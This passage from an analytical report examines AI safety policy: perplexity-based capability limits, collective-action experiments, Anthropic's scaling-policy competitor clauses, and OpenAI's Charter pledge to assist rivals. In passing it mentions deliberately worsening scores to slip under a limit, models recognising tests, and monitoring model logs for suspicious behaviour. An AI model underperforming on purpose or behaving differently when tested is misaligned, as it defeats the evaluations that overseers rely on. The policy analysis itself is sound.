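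Some press coverage nevertheless gave impossible figures. Under30CEO (2026), for example, put GPT-4's perplexity near 0.91. Pachocki's figures are log-perplexities, and he labels them that way, although he uses the shorter word for the general idea. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* got this right. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the chart uses the average negative natural logarithm, as in the formula above. That makes it easy to convert the values:

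| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New capabilities, of unknown kind |

OpenAI measured log-perplexity on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer less than five months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. If the faster rate continues, there is little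 time to negotiate a limit that would take effect before models reach the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities.

The acceleration might not be entirely real. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

### What a limit on perplexity would miss

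Pachocki admits that developers can't easily compare their scores, because they train and test on different data. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, while another splits the word in two and gives each half 0.5. Both give the whole word the same probability, but their log-perplexities are 1.39 and 0.69.

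Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead, which would remove this difference. He also showed that companies can compare results directly when they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, split into tokens the same way, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819.

Another weakness is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Pachocki says the measure is useful because new abilities tend to appear as perplexity falls, but he also says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. That makes it hard to justify any particular limit.

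Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's test were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same improvement would remove about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach this minimum, so evenly spaced limits would not mean equal increases in danger.

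Perplexity's most serious weakness as a measure for a safety agreement is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities, as Pachocki acknowledges, but does not change its score. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 scored little better on OpenAI's own chart than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's level might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

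In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and used each model's perplexity and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models of this type. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most, with a plausible range from a quarter to about two thirds. Ivanov isn't sure it does. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably move people and money into reasoning, and then the limit would slow them even less.

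Developers could also cheat by making their scores worse. Ivanov notes that a model that never produced the letter Z could be as capable as any other but would have an infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Companies normally want to score well on tests, but one close to an agreed limit would want to score badly. The score alone would prove little, so an outside auditor would need to inspect the model and how the company trained it.

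Even so, perplexity has an advantage over the computing-power threshold in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty because it reflects the gains developers keep making in training better models with the same computing power. An agreement could combine the two measures with tests of dangerous capabilities, and Pachocki proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

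Disagreement about where to put a limit can do more than delay an agreement. Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg showed this in a laboratory experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Students in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 chips to prevent a disaster. Ten of a player's chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too little, every member lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount beforehand, but neither was binding.

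When players knew that the group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, most groups contributed enough. Cooperation collapsed when the number could be anything from 100 to 200 and players would learn it only after contributing. Uncertainty about the size of the loss harmed cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold.

The payoffs explain why. If a group has exactly the 150 chips it needs, a player who holds back a €1 chip causes the disaster and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back the chip makes a disaster only one percentage point more likely. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 the chip would have earned, which is less than the €1 the player keeps. But contributing the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. The game is therefore something like a stag hunt when the threshold is known and a prisoner's dilemma when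 it is uncertain.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the amount of uncertainty. Groups almost always failed when the range of possible thresholds was wide, and often succeeded when it was narrow. With the payoffs above, the dividing line should be a range of about 16 chips, because holding back a €1 chip costs a player more than it saves only when the range is narrower than that.

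AI developers are in a worse position than the students in one respect, because they disagree about whether a threshold exists and how likely each value is, both of which the students knew. Better tests might reduce this disagreement, but the second experiment suggests that a small reduction may not change anyone's behaviour.

Agreeing on a number wouldn't solve this by itself, since the students could also set a target. Suppose developers chose a limit of 0.70. A model at 0.69 is probably not much more dangerous than one at 0.71, so each company would be tempted to go slightly over. The limit would work like a known threshold only if crossing it had an immediate and serious consequence, such as a heavy fine or the end of everyone else's restraint.

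The result also depends on the stakes. If the students had stood to lose €150 each, holding back a €1 chip would have cost them €1.55 on average, even with the widest range, so they would have had good reason to contribute. Similarly, a developer that expects a catastrophe to destroy everything it has might restrain itself even without knowing where the threshold lies. A developer that sees only a 10 per cent chance that a threshold exists would discount the loss tenfold, as if €150 were €15, and carry on.

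Unlike the students, who contributed once and then found out the result, developers train one model after another and may see warning signs before a disaster. This advantage lasts only if the tests keep working. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, and current methods of auditing their alignment to become less reliable.

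## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety policy, as Williams and Freund note. It published the policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. In the first version, what others did mattered only in an extreme emergency, but in the latest it determines whether Anthropic has promised to delay anything.

### From an emergency exception to a release clause

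Anthropic's original promise was unilateral. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

Version 1 made an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help prevent it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with government authorities. The exception would not have covered a commercial competitor with mediocre safeguards.

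In October 2024, version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a clause under which the company might lower its own required safeguards. The clause applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the existing risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

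That is close to a promise to seek joint action once acting alone has failed. But Anthropic did not specify a sum, deadline or law, and it could lower its safeguards without waiting to see whether the government responded. It also did not promise to approach more than one government, although the careless rival might be in another country.

Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, defended the 2026 rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones, although readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Version 2 does contain this warning, but version 1 limits it to the case of a reckless actor on the scale of a rogue state, so someone who read it in 2023 could reasonably have expected Anthropic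 to pause even if an ordinary competitor didn't.

### Plans for the company and recommendations for everyone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the company's general promise with two lists for each kind of dangerous capability. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second sets out what it thinks all frontier developers should do, but which it does not promise to do alone.

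For AI that can automate research, Anthropic plans to log all critical work on its models and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or the models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and regular public Risk Reports.

Its recommendations for the industry at the same level are much harder to meet. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that using or stealing the model would not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same should hold for malicious insiders with the highest level of access, and Anthropic says controls may have to cover the chief executive. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

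Anthropic's plans mostly describe activities, while its recommendations mostly describe results, so it could carry out every planned activity and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. This gap is widest for the most dangerous AI. For AI that could help someone with basic training make a known type of biological weapon, Anthropic expects to meet its own industry recommendation continuously. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and says it can't guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

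Promising to carry out an activity has the advantage that a company can complete it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It had moderate confidence of achieving this by January 2027, and reported that it had done so in October 2026. Goals like this are public targets, which Anthropic explicitly says are not hard commitments.

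The recommendations on security give developers a reason to want a joint scheme. Anthropic thinks that automated research would probably call for security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. That level is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Developers in a credible safety regime would no longer have to treat one another as threats to their model weights, so each new member would make security a little easier for the rest. They would still have to guard against thieves outside the regime.

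### What became of the release clause

When the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that it adds little to a danger others have already created. The rules for Risk Reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allow this argument, which was also the basis for the old release clause.

If it does, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also describe what it did to raise public awareness of the risk and to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy must approve the report, and if the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

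These procedures are better than version 2's, but the promise about regulation is weaker. Anthropic once promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, and now promises to report whatever steps it took. It still promises policy advocacy in general, but doesn't tie that promise to a decision to proceed despite a high risk.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's promises about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy. Two of them involve delay.

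| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
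| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to do as well, without necessarily delaying |

The promise for a company in the lead is the only one whose standard doesn't depend on what rivals do. It is also the most likely to expire, because delay shrinks the lead. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and considers any lead over two months significant. If it stops development completely while its rivals continue, the promise lapses after three months, even if its model still isn't safe.

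Leads in this industry are short. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would struggle to show that no competitor will "soon" have a similar model.

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on the word "soon", which it doesn't define. If "soon" means within twelve months, Anthropic is almost never in the lead, and the competitors that must all have strong safeguards include several Chinese companies. If it means within two months, Anthropic could count as leading more often, and when it didn't, it would have fewer competitors' safeguards to check. A longer period therefore makes both promises harder to trigger, even though a company that looks further ahead would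 normally be more cautious.

### A case with three developers

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals, B and C, are each about two months from a highly capable model. Anthropic and B have strong safeguards, and C has almost none. Anthropic then finds that its safeguards aren't enough to support a strong argument that its new model is safe.

Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead (B and C will soon have similar models) and not all its competitors have strong safety measures (C doesn't). If B has developed a better way to detect theft of model weights, and Anthropic could copy it cheaply, Anthropic must make a significant effort to do so, but it can continue training in the meantime.

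Anthropic would still have to carry out its company plans and publish its Risk Report, including the extra analysis if it relied on C's carelessness to justify continuing. Beyond that, it could decide whether to pause. In Appendix A, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the scenarios don't cover, and an April 2026 revision clarified that it may pause whenever it sees fit. Amodei presented delaying the company's next flagship model to January as a voluntary step of this kind.

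Small changes to the case would restore Anthropic's duty to delay. If C adopted strong safeguards and could prove it, Anthropic would have to delay until it matched its competitors' safeguards. The same would apply if C fell two years behind, because then only B would count. But if C adopted strong safeguards and kept them secret, Anthropic would have no strong evidence of them and so no duty to delay, just as if C's safeguards were weak.

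The promise works best when Anthropic is the one with weak safeguards. If B and C could both show that their models were safe but Anthropic couldn't, Anthropic would have to stop until it caught up.

Version 2 would also have let Anthropic continue in the original case, because C was about to cross a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, which is the situation the release clause was for. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation, but not pause. The old policy already provided for a careless rival, so the collective action problem can't fully explain the rewrite. As with any move from a release clause to a matching clause, the larger change is in cases where Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are.

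### When a model counts as highly capable

Both promises to delay also require a highly capable model, and Anthropic has had trouble defining one. Besides the test of whether a model could replace its research staff, Anthropic has one based on the pace of progress. In February 2026, a model met this second test if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July.

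Under the July wording, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

Anthropic's example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power, three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of such progress into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

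The July revision also specified that the threshold isn't met when AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have dropped from ninefold to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, producing two threefold gains a year instead of one, but the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The reasoning is sensible, but it reduces the number of cases in which the company could be obliged to delay.

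Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR, which had access to the unredacted version, thought the public one understated the acceleration and calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

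Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

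It is unclear what this means for Appendix A. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. The company has announced that it crossed the threshold, but it didn't name a model that does. The lead scenario also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind or when it expects them. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

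Even if a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic has committed to a delay only if it also has the required evidence about its competitors. It could therefore meet the threshold and proceed without breaking any promise in the appendix. Anthropic may still change these terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic was considering an update to keep humans in control of developing its models.

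### Release clauses at other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 release clause was stricter than Anthropic's old one in two respects. It applied only after a rival had released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's could apply when a rival was about to cross a threshold. It also required OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which Anthropic's did not. But unlike Anthropic's, it included no promise to press for regulation.

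Google DeepMind gave itself more freedom in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not say how it would decide whether others had fallen short.

Meta's February 2025 framework depends on rivals less directly. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, if it couldn't reduce the risk. If a competitor already offered a model that gave the same help, Meta's model would not meet that condition and the promise would not apply. Meta would not have to announce that it was relying on this exception.

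xAI's August 2025 framework used a fixed number for misuse. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions, such as those about biological and chemical weapons. A limit like this doesn't move when a rival is careless, but it measures only how often the model refuses, which is a small part of what could go wrong.

| Policy | What may justify weaker safeguards | What the company must do if it relies on this |
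|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | A reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers not adopting similar safeguards | Nothing specified |
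| OpenAI (April 2025) | A confirmed rival system without comparable safeguards | Judge that the change adds no meaningful risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A high industry-wide risk to which its own models add relatively little | Publish a comparison with competitors and an account of its advocacy, and get the approval of the board and the trust if the argument is important |

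None of these companies combines a strict release clause with a matching clause. A developer that did so would have a high standard by default, a narrow exception for when a rival is proven careless, and a duty to match any rival with a better standard.

### Did Anthropic abandon a promise to pause?

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, charges that the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy abandons the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists this among several charges from an exchange between Calvin and Amodei. The charge correctly describes the text, because the old policy made that promise, with an exception, and the new one has no general duty to stop.

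The timing is another reason for suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. This doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid that requirement, since a company whose tests no longer give clear answers also has an honest reason to change them.

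Critics also object that the least careful firm now sets the standard. This is partly right, since one careless competitor releases Anthropic from its duty to match the others. But Anthropic's company plans still apply however careless that competitor is, so Anthropic can't simply copy its safeguards. The least careful firm determines whether Anthropic must wait, but has much less influence over what Anthropic does while it continues.

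Anthropic's main reply is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. That depends on how much more dangerous other developers become when a careful one stops, and Anthropic gives no estimate of this.

In November, Amodei (2026) repeated the argument in a broader form in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a unilateral commitment with a very demanding condition, and only Anthropic can say when that condition has been met. The commitment is also in tension with the argument against pausing alone, since rivals would presumably continue then too.

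Amodei argues that a leading company can do more good by example. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own hiring experience, and it probably applies best to practices that are easy to copy. If the effect is as strong as he believes, it also supports his critics' case, because rivals that copy Anthropic's use of evaluators and reports might feel some pressure to copy a pause. Williams and Freund made this point about the old commitment's value as a signal.

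In his exchange with Calvin, Amodei also pointed to steps Anthropic had taken to its own disadvantage, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. Thezvi agrees that these steps disadvantaged the company, although he thinks other considerations forced several of them. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back when no promise requires it to. But a rival deciding whether to restrain itself needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and it can infer less from past discretion than from a binding promise.

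Objections intensified after Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement on 18 November condemning the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of publicly warning about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improving AI to potential investors as a competitive advantage.

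Williams and Freund narrowly side with Anthropic because they prefer a modest promise that a company keeps. They also value the new roadmaps and Risk Reports, though these still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. They worry most that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything to compensate. That would also weaken Anthropic's remaining promises, because its duty to match competitors with strong commitments has value only while such competitors exist.

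## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist another project

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This promise went much further than Anthropic's matching clause, which requires Anthropic only to be as careful as its rivals.

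OpenAI said it made this promise because the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

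### What the terms mean

OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned". The term presumably describes an organisation that wants AGI to benefit everyone, whereas "aligned" in AI safety usually describes a model that pursues the goals its developers intended. Two companies could both want AGI to benefit everyone and still disagree about who should have access to the best models. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that OpenAI wants truly general AI to reach as many people as possible, so OpenAI might decide that a rival that restricts access has the wrong values.

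OpenAI set no standard for "safety-conscious" either. A rival might qualify just by publishing a safety policy, or it might have to show that its safeguards work. A strict judge might reject every rival, given that the median company scored about 18 per cent in the 2025 assessment of twelve safety policies.

"Comes close" is the only part of the promise with a number attached: a better-than-even chance of success within two years, equivalent to a steady chance of more than about 29 per cent a year. But "success" could mean building AGI or building it safely. A rival with an 80 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, and an even chance that the result would be safe, would meet the condition on the first reading but not on the second, where its chance of success would be only 40 per cent.

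The promise also applies only if the rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Suppose a rival has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 70 per cent chance. The rival meets the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that it is closer.

### Who would decide

No one outside OpenAI is responsible for judging whether the promise's conditions have been met, so its directors would decide. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in October 2025. Under terms that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

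OpenAI put its promise to step aside under the Charter's heading "Long-term safety", which is a good reason to treat the decision as a safety issue. But as of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring.

The directors would have strong reasons to find that no rival qualified. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company. The Foundation's shares were worth close to $200 billion in September, and it would probably lose much of that if OpenAI stopped competing. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares only if the shares' value rises at least tenfold within 15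 years. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, so directors who voted to help a rival might lose their seats.

The rival would also have to accept any case-by-case agreement, and a company that was about to win might not want a competitor's staff inside its laboratories.

### What assistance would involve

OpenAI could stop competing by no longer training more capable models, or it could also stop selling the ones it has. If it kept selling them, it could use the revenue to finance the other project.

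OpenAI could lend the other project its researchers but couldn't make them go, and some would presumably join a third developer instead. Computing power would be easier to share, because a rival can train models on any suitable chips, but sharing it would be expensive. Altman writes that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, and the company would have to keep paying for capacity that no longer earned it anything.

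The most valuable intellectual property would be model weights, training methods and unpublished research. Under the California terms, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets, though lending staff or licensing a method might not count as a sale. Microsoft also has commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. For years, a provision would have ended those rights if OpenAI achieved AGI, but that provision appears to have ended on 27 April 2026 (Willison, 2026). Microsoft might therefore sell products based on the same OpenAI technology that another project was using.

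The California terms might also give the Foundation a way to assist another project itself. The company must provide the staff, research and intellectual property that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree. Since OpenAI counts helping others build safe AGI as success, the Foundation could arguably request these resources to help a rival. However, the parties must design any access to research and intellectual property to preserve their value, which would be difficult if a competitor received them.

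OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) later described a much less demanding kind of help. It summarised the clause as being about assisting other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them. OpenAI could do this by sharing tests for dangerous capabilities and tools for monitoring models, while keeping its chips and weights. This might also be safer than sharing computing power and better training methods, which could bring AGI sooner and leave the other project less time for precautions.

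### Had a rival already met the condition?

In early 2026, a blog post argued that OpenAI should already have stepped aside because it technically met its own triggering condition. According to a summary in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, Altman was then predicting AGI in roughly two years, and OpenAI's leading models ranked behind those of Anthropic and Google.

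The conclusion doesn't follow from those two facts. AGI could be likely within two years without any particular company having a better-than-even chance of building it. If three developers each had an independent 40 per cent chance, there would be about a 78 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, yet none would meet the suggested trigger. Altman was presumably also thinking of OpenAI's own progress, in which case his forecast is no evidence that a rival would build AGI first.

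Leaderboards compare only released models. They don't measure how much computing power each company will have next year, what its values are, or how careful it is. Anthropic and Google were both ahead, and OpenAI never said which project it would assist if two qualified.

OpenAI's promise did not oblige it to stop competing at once, even if a rival clearly met the suggested trigger. OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance, and left the specifics to an agreement with the project concerned, so it could continue without clearly breaking its promise.

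The argument is stronger as a criticism of how OpenAI treated the promise. OpenAI was close to the situation the clause describes when its chief executive expected AGI in about two years and two rivals had better-ranked models. A company that took the promise seriously would at least have opened talks with those rivals or explained why neither qualified. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had given little public sign of how it viewed the obligation.

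OpenAI might now argue that the promise no longer applies. On 3 September 2026, around the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to the blog techtrenches.dev. If OpenAI has already built AGI, no rival can come close to building it first. But Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and the blog's author objects that OpenAI never showed that Astra met the Charter's definition. OpenAI could thus end its own promise by deciding that its model counts as AGI.

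### What the 2025 restructuring preserved

Before the restructuring, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm included OpenAI's duty to the Charter. A passage quoted in Not For Private Gain put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI's first restructuring proposal, in December 2024, didn't mention the Charter.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware brought the Charter back. In its October 2025 agreement with California, OpenAI agreed that the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." Delaware obtained a similar commitment that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*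 (2025). An attorney in the Delaware office called the Charter one of the key concessions.

The California agreement and Delaware's announcement don't mention the promise to stop competing and assist, which survived only in the Charter. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI renewed the promise by readopting the Charter. It also says the promise would legally bind the company only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has not done.

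OpenAI may also be able to change the Charter without warning. It must give California at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to change the company's mission, but the agreement doesn't require notice of changes to the Charter. It is unclear whether OpenAI could delete the clause and still comply by publishing the rest of the Charter.

### What OpenAI's 2026 principles left out

On 26 April 2026, six months after the restructuring, Altman published five principles that he said guided OpenAI's work: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He didn't mention stepping aside for another project. He promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but didn't explain this omission.

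Altman may have changed his mind about whether one project should lead. In the same document, he warned against a handful of companies controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Desmarais reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that Altman also compared AGI to a "ring of power" on his personal blog that month and wrote that nobody should have the ring. Under the 2018 promise, OpenAI would have strengthened whichever careful project was closest to building AGI.

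Desmarais also writes that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". This overstates the evidence, because Altman didn't withdraw the Charter. According to Not For Private Gain, it was still on OpenAI's website in September, with the clause intact. OpenAI therefore had two published sets of principles, only one of which included the promise.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm whether it was still committed to the promise, and to describe any preparations, in its first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards. This is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing.

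### One rival or a joint project

Even if OpenAI kept its promise in full, helping one rival would not be multilateral action, because the agreement would involve only two companies and every other developer could carry on as before.

Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent. If one of them stops and assists another, that chance falls to 19 per cent, provided the remaining two become no more dangerous. It would return to 27 per cent if the risk from each of the two rose to about 14.6 per cent. The assisted project might use a larger lead to take more care, but the third developer might hurry to catch up.

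If every developer made the same promise, the others would all join the leading project once it came close to building AGI. They wouldn't get stuck waiting for one another, as they might with matching clauses, because the leader wouldn't have to restrain itself first. But they would need to agree on which project was leading and whether it was careful enough. Each company would also have a reason to race for the lead, since the leader would get everyone else's help.

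Some people have instead proposed a joint international AI project, often compared to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund and govern together. A developer that joined would still contribute staff, computing power and intellectual property, but to a body its members controlled jointly rather than to a competitor that would own the results. If other companies could continue the same work outside the project, though, it would be just one more competitor. Stopping them would require laws in every country with a frontier developer.

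A developer could promise to join such a project before it existed. For example, it could promise to contribute a fifth of its computing power once the United States, China and two other frontier developers had joined. Anyone could check whether this minimum participation condition had been met, and the developer would not have to decide whether a rival had the right values.

No frontier developer appears to have made a promise like this. The Seoul commitments concern each company's own models, and Anthropic's promises about competitors concern matching their safeguards and delaying its own work. The closest is a sentence in Altman's April principles, where he expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further. That would involve more parties than the Charter's promise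 and so come closer to multilateral action. But Altman presented it as an expectation, and he didn't say what would trigger it or whether OpenAI would wait if the others refused.

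## The 2026 pledges to slow down together

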